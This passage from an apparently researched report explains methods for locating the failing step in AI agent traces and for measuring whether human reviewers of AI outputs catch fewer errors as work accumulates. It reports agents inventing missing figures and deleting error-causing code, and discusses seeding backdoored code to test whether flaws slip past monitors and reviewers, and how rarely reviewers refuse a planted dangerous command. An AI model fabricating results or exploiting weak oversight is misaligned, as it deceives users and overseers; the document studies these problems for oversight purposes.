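These figures add up to the same totals as before. But among people with accented names, the agent fails just as often when it searches only once as when it searches three times. If the office told the agent to stop repeating its searches, that would save some computing time but wouldn't help the claimants. If only eight of the 40 runs in the middle row had failed, the repeated searching would look much more like a cause of the failures.

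In *Taxi*, a technical report by the company Rival on its own software for analysing traces, Dar (2026) measured how strongly the case affects an agent's actions. Four agents, each running on a different model, had examined the same 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in computer code. Dar scored the similarity between runs by comparing how often each type of action occurred. Two different models working on the same warning scored 0.58 on average, while one model working on two different warnings scored 0.29. The actions depended more on the case than on the model, so a pattern that is common in failed runs may just be typical of the cases that agents get wrong.

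Comparing similar cases helps only with the kinds of difficulty that the office has thought to record. Reading traces can reveal others, so an analyst should read both successful and failed runs that contain the pattern. In the invented office, she might find that the ten successful runs used a tax return the claimant had uploaded.

She should also look at the steps before the pattern. If the agent copied a tax number wrongly at step two, every later search was bound to fail because of that copying error.

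The best test is to change one thing and run the same claims again. If the office makes the agent search only once and it still fails on about 30 of the 40 claims, the repeated searching was a symptom. If the office repairs the search tool and most of the 40 come out right, the faulty tool was the cause.

### Maps of the usual path

Process mining uses a log of timed events to map how work normally proceeds. Each kind of action is a point on the map, and arrows show how often one action follows another. The office can then look for runs that leave the usual path.

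For example, suppose that in claims with foreign pay, the invented office's agent follows a search of the tax records with a currency conversion 70% of the time, another search 25% of the time, and the payment calculation 5% of the time. A simple measure of how usual a run is averages the logarithms of these probabilities over all its steps:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \log P(a_{i+1} \mid a_i)$$

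Here $a_i$ is the $i$-th of the run's $n$ actions. The runs with the lowest values are the most unusual. Dividing by the number of transitions keeps long runs from looking unusual just because they are long. Among the runs that went straight from the search to the calculation, an analyst might find some where the agent treated Polish złoty as euros.

Counting patterns finds only the exact sequences someone chose to count, whereas a map can flag a departure that has happened only once, and it doesn't require knowing which runs failed. But an unusual run can still be correct. For example, some foreign employers pay in euros, so the agent is right to skip the conversion. In Dar's data on security warnings, the agents in the most unusual runs read test files, templates and configuration files. Most of these runs ended with the agent correctly dismissing the warning, because the code was not part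 of the working product.

The reverse problem is more serious. If the agent forgot the conversion in 95% of these claims, the map would show the omission as the usual path and flag the few runs in which the agent did the conversion. Someone who knows the work has to check the map before using it to judge individual runs.

A map of this kind considers only the current action when it estimates the next one, which sounds crude. For the agents that Dar studied, it lost very little. Knowing the current action cut the uncertainty about the next from 4.2 to 3.3 bits, and also knowing the action before that removed at most another 0.02. (This concerns predicting the next step. It doesn't follow that longer sequences are useless for predicting failure.)

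*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) describes software that groups the actions in an agent's logs into a map, then analyzes the text the agent produced at each point. A language model proposes features that might distinguish good runs from bad, such as whether the agent gave a reason for its choice. A decision tree then ranks the features by how well they separate the two groups.

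The ranking uses Gini impurity, which for two outcomes is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the failure rate. It is zero when all runs end the same way and highest when half of them fail. In the invented office, the 500 runs together have an impurity of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Splitting them by the repeated-search pattern gives two groups with impurities of 0.375 and 0.258, which average 0.267 when weighted by group size. The split reduces impurity by 0.053, and the tree splits on whichever feature reduces it most.

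David and colleagues also test each tree on runs that it hasn't seen. If the tree can't separate failures from successes well enough, the software makes no change at that point on the map. Otherwise, a language model turns the top features into corrections and adds them to the agent's instructions. In tests on four sets of tasks, these corrections made the agents significantly more accurate, including by 5.2 percentage points on web research tasks. The method did about as well as three of the five existing ways of improving instructions, and better than the other two.

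David and colleagues changed the agents and measured them again, which gives better evidence about causes than counts alone. The results show that the corrections together helped, but not that every feature they addressed had been causing failures.

David and colleagues acknowledge that comparing failed runs with successful ones can't reveal a defect present in every run, so their software needs a separate check for such defects.

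### Ranking actions by how they concentrate in failures

Spectrum analysis comes from software testing. Engineers run many tests, record which parts of a program each test uses, and rank the parts by how far they concentrate in the failed tests. For any action, let $n_{cf}$ be the number of failed runs that contain it, $n_{uf}$ the number of failed runs that don't, and $n_{cs}$ the number of successful runs that contain it. Two common scores are

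$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{n_{cf}}{\sqrt{(n_{cf}+n_{uf})(n_{cf}+n_{cs})}}$$

$$\text{Kulczynski2} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n_{cf}}{n_{cf}+n_{uf}} + \frac{n_{cf}}{n_{cf}+n_{cs}}\right)$$

Kulczynski2 averages the share of failures that contain the action with the failure rate of runs that contain it. For the repeated searches in the invented office, these are 30% and 75%, so Kulczynski2 is 0.525.

The choice of score affects how actions rank. Reading the claim form is harmless, but the agent does it in all 500 runs, so its Kulczynski2 score is 0.60, the average of 100% and 20%, which places it above the repeated searches. Ochiai correctly ranks the searches above the form, but only narrowly, at 0.47 to 0.45. An office that uses either score should first set aside the actions that occur in nearly every run.

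In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to systems in which several AI agents work together. Their tool, FAMAS, takes one failed run and repeats its task 20 times. The agents behave a little differently each time, so some repeats may succeed. In one example, the agents had to find a figure in a University of Leicester paper. The failed runs usually contained a badly worded web search, while the successful runs used a better one.

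All 21 runs are of the same task, so case difficulty can't explain why some fail and others succeed. This is an advantage over the counts above, but an action linked to failure may still only accompany another action that causes it.

A language model first groups actions that mean the same thing despite different wording. FAMAS then gives each action a score:

$$S = \alpha \cdot K_\lambda \cdot (1+\beta)(1+\gamma)$$

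$K_\lambda$ is Kulczynski2 with a discount for repetition: a run that contains an action $f$ times counts as $\lambda^{f-1}$ runs, with $\lambda$ normally 0.9. The factor $\beta$ is the action's share of everything that agent did, and $\gamma$ is the share of the agent's runs in which the action occurs. The last factor, $\alpha$, depends on how many times the action occurs in the original failed run:

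$$\alpha = 1 + \log_{1/\lambda} f$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.9, $\alpha$ is 1 for an action that occurs once, 7.6 for one that occurs twice, and 11.4 for one that occurs three times, while $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together can at most quadruple a score. FAMAS therefore gives repeated actions much more weight. This helps find a bad search that an agent keeps making, but it could easily miss a single error, such as a miscopied tax number.

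Repeating a task also takes time, about 105 minutes per failure on average for the full procedure. An office would have to give the agent a copy of its records so that the repeats don't send real payments or letters. Someone must also know whether each repeat succeeded. The repeats will miss a temporary fault that has since cleared, such as a service that was down last Tuesday but works today.

### Reading for the first wrong step

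A person or a language model can also read each failed trace, find the earliest step that went wrong, and assign it to a category. The first error often causes the later ones, which is also why ErrorMap looks for the first major error in a single answer. But agents correct some of their mistakes, so the first mistake in a trace may be harmless. Ge and colleagues look for the "decisive error", the action that puts the system into a state from which it never recovers.

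Lau and colleagues identified the failing steps in the GPT-5.4 agent's runs on the banking tasks and sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code and formulas | 41% | The agent deletes a line of code that causes an error instead of correcting it |
| Reasoning and logic | 27% | The agent adds cost savings to revenue |
| Retrieval and persistence | 18% | The agent gives up on data after an obstacle |
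| Grounding and fabrication | 13% | The agent invents a missing figure |

The categories are useful because they point to different remedies. In one retrieval failure, four of the agent's five requests for company filings failed. The error message included an instruction to list the available filings first, using a tool the agent had already used successfully. The agent sent the same four requests again, got the same errors, and finished the task with one document out of five. A clear instruction about how to handle failed requests might prevent this, but it wouldn't help an agent that doesn't know how bankers treat cost savings.

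Sorting requires a rule about what counts as a wrong step. In the drug comparison, the first problem was that no filings were available. But the agent had searched for them properly, and its first mistake was inventing the trial results. Lau and colleagues file the case under fabrication, which makes sense if the aim is to correct the agent. An office that wants to know which data sources it lacks would do better to record the missing filings too.

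If the office uses a language model to read the traces, it should ask the model for the number of the step that spoiled the work, a quotation from the trace and a reason why no later step repaired the damage. It should also have people code some of the same traces without seeing the model's answers. On the banking tasks, Lau and colleagues' automatic grader agreed with bankers 88.2% of the time about whether finished work met a given requirement, which is a different task from finding the step that spoiled it.

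### How often the methods find the responsible step

Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which three experts had agreed on the responsible agent and step. They compared it with three methods by Zhang and colleagues that use OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the log. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error.

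| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Language model, whole log | 51.9% | 10.4% |
| Language model, step by step | 28.1% | 13.3% |
| Language model, repeated halving | 32.0% | 13.5% |
| Language model, step by step, with the task's right answer | 35.0% | 19.7% |
| Ochiai score on repeated runs | 54.4% | 21.7% |
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.4% |

The best method identified the right step in fewer than a third of cases, and the language models did no better than guessing unless they had the right answer to the task. The comparison slightly favors FAMAS, because it also needs the right answer to tell which of its repeated runs succeeded. The fairest comparison is therefore with the model that had the answer, which scored 19.7%. These results date from September 2025 and GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so a current model would probably do better.

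The averages also combine very different results for short and long runs. In the 126 runs of ten steps or fewer, the model with the right answer found the faulty step slightly more often than FAMAS, 25.5% compared with 23.8%. In the other 58 runs, which had up to 65 steps, FAMAS was right 41.4% of the time and the best language model 8.8%. A model has more to misread in a long run. In the Leicester example, the model blamed a step that contained the words "Error" and "file not found", but the real fault was the badly worded search, which looked normal.

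FAMAS is still fairly useful with less computing. It found the right step in 54 of the 184 runs with 20 repeats, and in 46 on average with five.

An office that looks at many failures can tolerate more mistakes in locating the faulty step than an engineer who is fixing one failure. If 100 failures have the same cause and the method names the right step in 29 of them, that step may still be the one named most often, provided the other 71 answers are scattered. But if the method tends to pick steps with error messages, many of those 71 answers may agree on the same wrong step and outnumber the correct ones. The office should have someone read a sample of traces before it acts on such a count.

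The four methods also need different things and tend to miss different faults:

| Method | What it needs besides traces | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting subsequences | The outcome of each run | Faults that leave the order of actions unchanged |
| Process mining | Enough runs to show the usual path | Faults on the usual path |
| Spectrum analysis | Repeats of the same case, with outcomes | Faults in every repeat, and temporary ones |
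| Reading for the first wrong step | A reader who knows the work | Faults in steps that look normal |

Counting and process mining take little effort once the actions have names, so an office can apply them to every run. It makes sense to reserve repeated runs and careful reading for the patterns these methods find.

### Clustering steps on a large scale

A busy agent can produce millions of steps, and having a language model read them all would be expensive. Taxi, the software that Dar describes, avoids this by clustering individual steps. It turns the text of each step into a vector once and groups the vectors with k-means, using only a sample to find the centres if there are many steps. A language model then reads only a few steps from each cluster to name it. When new runs arrive, Taxi assigns their steps to the existing clusters.

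Engineers can also define clusters by text patterns, such as a tool's name or a standard error message, and search all the steps with ordinary database queries. Much of what agents write is repetitive enough for this to work well. A third method, still experimental, uses a small decision model to assign steps to written definitions.

Dar describes five faults that Rival's users found in this way. In one, a cluster contained many searches that had found nothing. Inspection showed that they had failed because a tool was reporting "no matches" for valid search patterns that did have matches. The agents tried other approaches and often completed their tasks anyway. No single run looked faulty, and comparing failed with successful runs might not have revealed much either. Users found the fault because so many searches had failed in the same way.

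In another case, someone had revoked the credential that the agents used to log in to an outside service, and many unrelated runs then failed at the login. The failed logins were nearly identical, so they formed their own cluster. Users could therefore see a single incident, where they might otherwise have investigated each run separately.

The search case suggests that the search tool may be at fault in the invented office. An analyst who reads the cluster of "no match" results would repeatedly see names like Müller and Muñoz. She could then search for someone with an accented name whose record she knows exists. If the tool finds nothing, the agent kept searching because the tool can't handle accented letters, and the office needs to repair it.

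Dar presents the five cases as anecdotes from users of the company's own product. These anecdotes can't show how many clusters were meaningless or how many faults Taxi missed. The claim that Taxi handles millions of steps also comes from the company. The largest collection Dar analyses in the report, the runs on security warnings, has 87,140 steps from 10,515 runs.

Dar also notes that steps containing long blocks of code are hard to cluster, because the code can outweigh the part that matters. Dar adds that old clusters may fit badly once agents change their behaviour, and that Taxi still needs extra work to handle multi-agent systems.

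The same data also show that a sequence of steps can leave out a lot. When two models reached opposite verdicts on a security warning, their investigations were almost as similar as when they agreed. In one case, two models read the same three files in the same order and looked up the same reference material, yet one reported a security flaw and the other a false alarm. Similarly, the sequence of steps would not reveal that an agent had read a yearly salary as monthly if it opened the right payslip, searched the right tax records, and calculated the payment in the usual order.

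## Measuring whether reviewers catch less as work accumulates

When an AI agent reads a yearly salary as monthly, the caseworker who reviews the claim can still catch the mistake. To find out whether she catches fewer such mistakes late in the day, or after months of similar claims, the office has to compare her catch rate at different times. It already has the acceptance rate, which is the share of AI outputs that reviewers let stand.

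In the invented benefits office, the 600 overrides in the first 10,000 claims amount to an acceptance rate of 94.0%. If it rises to 95.8% in the next 10,000, the reason is as unclear as it was for a falling override count:

| Invented office | First 10,000 claims | Next 10,000, if the AI improved | Next 10,000, if review weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| Catch rate | 49% | 49% | 26% |
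| False-flag rate | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Acceptance rate | 94.0% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Claims with an escaped error | 4.1% | 2.0% | 5.9% |

If $e$ is the AI's error rate, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-flag rate, the acceptance rate is

$$A = 1 - e\,c - (1-e)\,f$$

The acceptance rate alone can't determine all three unknown rates. If the false-flag rate had also changed, dropping from 2.3% to 0.3% while the other two rates stayed the same, acceptance would again be 95.8%, but reviewers would have made about 28 wrong overrides instead of 210 and missed no more errors than before.

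### Review time, comments and edits

Review time is just as ambiguous. A caseworker may decide faster because she has learned where to look or has stopped looking. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found that experts read mammograms faster as a session went on, with no measurable fall in the share of cancers they detected. Longer times are also hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* measured the hours from when an AI agent submitted code to when a person reviewed it, which includes time in the queue. An office can record when a caseworker opens and closes each file, but she may have a file open without reading it.

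Reviewers who write fewer comments may be paying less attention, or may have less to object to. *Habituation at the Gate* found that reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less, and treats this as a sign of habituation. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and the paper acknowledges that it had no direct measure of code quality. Counting edits can also mislead, because a caseworker who polishes the wording of every letter but never checks the payment would have a high count.

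The EDPS defines effective oversight by its tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Review time, comments and edits measure activity, so they can't show whether oversight is effective in this sense.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a measure closer to outcomes for companies that use AI in their own research. For random samples of AI outputs, a company would record what kind of human review each one received, how much AI helped with that review, what defects the output had, and when someone found them. Dividing the defects found during review by all the defects found gives a rough catch rate. This rate will be too high because some defects are never found, and it will be most inflated for recent work, whose missed defects have had the least time to surface. To compare two periods fairly, the company would have to count only the defects found within the same length of time after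 each.

Blind re-review finds missed errors sooner but takes a lot of work. At an error rate of 8%, the invented office would have to re-review about 1,200 random claims to find 97 AI errors, and a similar number from a later period for comparison.

### Seeded cases

A method that takes less work is to give reviewers seeded cases, whose right answers the office already knows. Each one looks like ordinary work but includes a wrong AI output, and the office records whether the reviewer notices the error.

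Real mistakes make the most convincing seeds. The office can take an old claim that the AI got wrong, confirm the right answer with two independent experts, change the names and dates, and attach the AI's original output. The share of seeds that reviewers catch will depend on which mistakes the office chooses. In the invented audit, reviewers had already caught 130 of the 148 AI errors the office found, because the office examined a much larger share of overridden claims than of accepted ones. If it drew seeds at random from those 148, most would be errors that a reviewer had found easy enough to catch. Across all 10,000 claims, slightly more than half of the errors escaped, so about half of the seeds should be of that kind. The office found only 18 of those, so it would have to write variants, such as the same misreading of a different payslip.

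A computer should choose at random which caseworker gets each seed and when. If the office wants to compare the first and last hours of the day, the computer should assign each seed to one or the other at random, so that the hard ones don't end up mostly in the last hours. No caseworker should see the same seed twice. The managers who distribute the work shouldn't know which claims are seeds, and the software must stop each seed after the caseworker decides it, before a payment or letter goes out.

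The number of seeds depends on how small a fall the office wants to detect. If the catch rate falls from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with $\bar{p}$ their average, each period needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

seeds. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the office would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 60% to 40%, it needs about 97 early seeds and 97 late ones. For a fall from 60% to 50%, it needs about 388 of each.

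At 50 claims a day, a caseworker would need about four days to review 194 seeds, or 2% of the time needed for 10,000 claims. The formula assumes the responses are independent. If the office shows everyone the same ten seeds, one unusually easy seed will affect many responses, and the office will need more responses. It will also need more if it wants a separate answer for foreign-income claims, on which its reviewers catch only 30% of errors.

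In some workplaces, software decides which cases a person sees. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose seeding flaws, such as code changes with hidden backdoors, in the work of AI agents inside the companies that develop them. Each company would report the share of flaws that got past both its automated monitors and its human reviewers. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in a similar way. They say nobody has yet run or published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

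Testing the whole process is valuable, but it may provide little information about the reviewers. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite. Most seeded flaws might therefore never reach a person, and the company could not use those to measure how carefully people read. To measure that, it would also have to place some seeded flaws directly in the reviewers' queue.

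### Projected threats at airports

Airports have used seeded cases for years, but the idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote a 1964 discussion of it by the psychologist Donald Broadbent, about people who monitor radar or inspect industrial products.

In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The security screener presses a button if he sees a threat, and the system tells him when the threat was projected. It also records his hit rate, the share of projected threats he detects. Many countries require the system. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), many airports apply EU rules by requiring a screener whose hit rate is below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before screening again. Clinical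 laboratories in the United States must similarly process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

Seeds work poorly if people can recognise them. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 24% of the images had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images. The figure was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag.

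Screeners at this airport detected 88% of projected threats on average. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such hit rates probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find, because the unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They consider the hit rate more useful for comparing screeners than as an absolute measure. People who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test, which supports using the hit rate for comparison.

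Recognisable seeds can also hide a decline. Suppose that caseworkers in the invented office recognise a third of the seeds, perhaps because the claim numbers are out of sequence, and always flag them. If their catch rate on the rest falls from 60% to 40%, the measured rate across all seeds will fall from 73% to 60%. The office would need about twice as many seeds to detect this smaller fall with the same power. Before using its seeds, the office can ask a few experienced caseworkers to pick them out of a pile of ordinary claims. If the caseworkers do better than chance, the seeds need to be made harder to recognise.

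### When seeds change the reviewer

People tend to miss things they rarely encounter. An office that adds errors to the queue makes errors more common, which may improve the performance it is trying to measure.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each target appeared in a tenth of the 150 ordinary trials. In part of the experiment, the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a target. When every extra target was the same letter, students became better at finding that letter in the ordinary trials but no better at finding the other one. In a later experiment that tracked eye movements, participants looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen more often.

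If the benefits office seeds only misread salaries, its caseworkers may start looking for misread salaries. They would then catch a larger share of the seeds, but their catch rate on wrongly recorded rents might not change. The effect would probably be weaker than in the experiment, where a quarter of the trials were extra ones and the targets were simple shapes. Still, the office should seed several types of error and keep the number and mix of seeds the same in the periods it compares.

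Seeded errors distort the reviewers' work more when real errors are rarer. In the invented office, adding 194 seeds to 10,000 real claims would raise the share of wrong outputs from 8% to 9.8%. If the AI erred on only 0.5% of claims, the same seeds would raise the share to 2.4%, almost five times the AI's real error rate.

Feedback also complicates the measurement. Airports tell screeners about projected threats immediately, which makes sense because they also use the system for training. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, students who received feedback found 75% of the targets in ordinary trials, compared with 68% for those who didn't. An office that wants to know whether attention fades over a day should give feedback only after the study ends, since each message could make the reviewer more alert.

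The office should also remove one real claim from the queue for every seed it adds, because the extra work may itself tire the reviewers. Reviewers who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual, so Pistillo and colleagues expect seeded tests to overstate how many real flaws people catch. The office could measure this overstatement by comparing the catch rate on seeds with the rate from a blind audit of the same months.

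### Ability to spot errors and willingness to flag them

A fall in the catch rate can mean that reviewers have become worse at recognising errors, or only that they want more evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory, which Langer and colleagues apply to human oversight, provides separate measures of the two.

Imagine that each AI output makes a reviewer more or less suspicious. Correct outputs usually cause little suspicion and wrong ones more, but the two overlap, because some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer flags an output when her suspicion exceeds some threshold. In the simplest version, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* outlines, both kinds of output produce bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position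 of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. (This $c$ is not the catch rate.)

$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false-flag rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{catch rate}) + z(\text{false-flag rate})\right]$$

Here $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 3% becomes −1.88. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 3% of correct outputs has a $d'$ of 0.25 + 1.88 = 2.13. Her catch rate could fall to 40% in either of these ways:

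| Invented reviewer | Catch rate | False-flag rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Later, if she is more reluctant to flag | 40% | 0.85% | 2.13 | 1.32 |
| Later, if she is worse at spotting errors | 40% | 3% | 1.63 | 1.07 |

In the middle row, she can tell right from wrong as well as before but objects less often. In the last row, she is worse at telling them apart. The criterion also rises in that row, although she flags correct outputs as often as before, because it is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which shifted when the curve for wrong outputs moved closer to the other. It is therefore best to look at $d'$ first.

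The two changes affect claimants differently. Over 10,000 claims with 800 AI errors, a reviewer with the original rates would correct 480 errors and wrongly override 276 correct decisions, a net gain of 204 correct decisions. The more reluctant reviewer would correct 320 and wrongly override 78, a net gain of 242. The less able reviewer would also correct 320 but wrongly override 276, a net gain of only 44. By this count, reluctance would leave slightly more claimants with the right result than the original rates, although 160 more errors would go uncorrected. An office that considers a wrongly refused benefit much worse than an unnecessary override would still want to reverse the reluctance.

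To detect a fall in the false-flag rate from 3% to 0.85% with 80% power, the office would need to know how reviewers handled about 640 correct outputs in each period. Seeding that many would be wasteful. Every wrong override is in the log, so the office can instead re-review a sample of overrides, as it did in its audit, and estimate the number of correct outputs from the accepted claims.

Lapses of attention can make these measures misleading. Suppose the same reviewer begins to approve one claim in three without reading it but reads the others as well as ever. Her catch rate falls to 40% and her false-flag rate to 2%, which gives a $d'$ of 1.80. This looks like a loss of ability, but her $d'$ would recover if she read every claim.

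### Position in the session, breaks and experience

Even a well-measured decline in the catch rate may come from a change in the cases rather than from reviewer fatigue. Reviewers in the invented office catch 60% of errors in ordinary claims and 30% in foreign-income claims. If all the foreign-income claims arrived after lunch, mixed with ordinary ones, the catch rate would fall from 60% in the morning to 43% in the afternoon even if no reviewer was tired.

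Random order prevents this, because each type of claim is then equally likely to come early or late. Reviewers should not be able to undo the random order by setting difficult files aside for later. If the office can't randomise the order of every claim, it can at least randomise the position of the seeds.

As another safeguard, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used data from a trial in the English breast screening programme, where two experts examine each woman's mammograms. In one arm, the experts read each batch in opposite orders, so the women who came early for one came late for the other. Changes that appeared over the session for both experts could hardly be due to differences between the women. To measure how many cancers the experts had missed, the researchers counted those that caused symptoms within three years of a clear result.

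In the benefits office, a regression can separate the remaining influences. For each AI error with a known answer, let $P$ be the probability that the reviewer catches it:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a_r + b_k + \beta_1\,\text{position} + \beta_2\,\text{time since break} + \beta_3\,\text{experience}$$

The term $a_r$ accounts for the skill of reviewer $r$, and $b_k$ accounts for the difficulty of case $k$. Position is the number of claims the reviewer has already decided that day, and experience is the number of the AI's outputs she has ever reviewed. A negative $\beta_1$ means she becomes less likely to catch an error as the day goes on. The office can fit the same model to correct outputs, with $P$ as the probability of a wrong flag, to see whether she is just flagging fewer outputs overall, whether or not they are correct.

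Position and experience need separate terms because a decline within a day disappears overnight and a decline over months doesn't. Say $\beta_1$ is −0.01 per claim and $\beta_3$ is −0.1 per thousand claims, and ignore the effect of breaks. A new caseworker who catches 60% of errors at the start of her first day will catch about 48% after 50 claims. After a night's rest, she will be back to almost 60%. But after 5,000 claims, or 100 working days, she will start the day at 48% and finish it at about 36%. The office would miss the long-run decline if it compared only mornings with afternoons, and the daily one if it compared only January with June.

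Caseworkers also become more skilled with experience. If learning and habituation cancel each other out, $\beta_3$ will be close to zero even though the caseworker has grown used to approving the AI's outputs.

If everyone stops at noon, the effect of breaks is hard to separate from the effect of position, so it helps if people take breaks at different times. Records rarely show when a break happened. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues treated any gap of 20 minutes between decisions as a break, since an expert would very rarely spend that long on one case. They then repeated the analysis with gaps of 10, 60, 180 and 480 minutes to see whether the definition affected the results.

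Experts chose how long to read, so only those who liked long sessions reached the 150th case. If those experts were faster or recalled fewer women for further tests, the average would change over the session even if no individual changed. The researchers therefore also repeated the analysis using only sessions above a certain length, so that the same people contributed to the early and late cases. An office could do the same by comparing the first and fortieth claims only on days when the caseworker reached the fortieth.

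Over the long run, the date advances as a caseworker gains experience, and the vendor may update the AI, so the regression should also include the date and the AI's version. *Habituation at the Gate* fitted a regression with both experience and calendar date for each of 343 reviewers, and found that approval was more closely linked to experience. But if a reviewer works at a steady pace, her experience and the date rise together, and it is hard to separate their effects with a regression on her cases alone. Comparing reviewers who started in different months helps, because the office can then compare a newcomer and a veteran on the same day. The method also had to leave out 57 reviewers who had always or never approved, including five who had always approved and may have been the most worrying.

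A model with this many terms needs a lot of data. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had data on more than a million women and over 10,000 cancers. With 194 seeds, the invented office could detect one large change but not separate five small ones. It can combine seeds from several quarters and, until it has enough, plot missed seeds on a cumulative-sum chart.

### Fair use of individual scores

Once an office has seeded cases, its managers may want to know which caseworkers miss the most. Suppose that 40 caseworkers each receive 20 seeds in a quarter, each has a true catch rate of 60%, and the office reprimands anyone who catches fewer than half. On average, about five people will receive a reprimand through bad luck alone. With 100 seeds each, the average would be less than one, but collecting that many takes 100 working days if seeds make up 2% of the work.

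A multilevel model, like the kind Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used, reduces the role of luck by moving uncertain scores towards the average. Suppose a caseworker catches eight of her 20 seeds, a raw score of 40%. If the average is 60% and her colleagues' true rates typically differ from it by about ten percentage points, the model would estimate hers at about 51%. The model should also adjust for the difficulty of the seeds, or specialists in foreign-income claims will look careless because they do the hardest work.

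Scores should always include false flags, or caseworkers will have a reason to override too much.

Even in aviation, the evidence for judging individuals by their scores is incomplete. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes the reliability and validity of projected-threat data as poorly researched and unconfirmed. That is a good reason to respond to a low score with more seeds, and then with training, before anyone considers discipline. Caseworkers should know that the office uses seeds and who will see the results. They should also be able to challenge a seed after the test, because its expected answer may be wrong. If it is, the office should remove that seed from everyone's score.

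*Habituation at the Gate* suggests that organisations take a second look at long runs of approvals by one reviewer. This is reasonable if it means re-reviewing some of the cases, but a long run alone proves little. A careful caseworker who accepts 94% of outputs has about a 4.5% chance of accepting all 50 in a day. In an office with 40 such caseworkers, one or two would accept all 50 on a typical day.

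## What studies show about reviewers under load

Results are mixed on whether people reviewing cases at work catch fewer errors as the cases pile up. Programmers who reviewed code by AI agents approved more of it as they gained experience, and testers in a company's experiment were less likely to stop a dangerous command late in a session. Mammogram readers and telephone nurses, by contrast, showed little or no decline. The work studied lasted from an hour to several months, and only some researchers could count missed errors.

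### Rising approval of AI-written code

*Habituation at the Gate* used records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin had proposed changes to public projects, and reviewers could approve each change, request revisions or only comment. The study followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these changes and together wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

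The reviews fall into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time. These are the first and last:

| AI-written code | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Revisions requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment only (the remainder) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comments fell by 22%. Approval changed most between the two extremes. Between the first and second halves of people's reviews, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change.

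Three controls rule out some simple explanations for the rise in approval of AI-written changes. The typical size of a proposed change stayed about the same, so reviewers weren't just getting smaller changes to check. They also hadn't become more lenient about all code, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Approval of AI-written changes was 30.7% in January, but by June it was about 10 points higher than the rate for human-written ones. Among people who had reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts (9 to 10 points) for Copilot, Codex and Devin, so an improvement in only one agent would not explain the rise.

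None of these controls measures the quality of the code. The agents' makers updated them during 2025, and if all the agents improved, careful reviewers would have approved more AI-written changes without becoming more lenient towards human ones. Approval was more closely linked to experience than to date, which is some evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The workload may also have grown. The median wait between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could reflect a longer queue. But approval did not clearly rise most among the reviewers whose waits grew most.

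### One dangerous command per tester

An experiment with a planted error avoids the problem of unknown quality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports one on the company's coding agent, which can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.)

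Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

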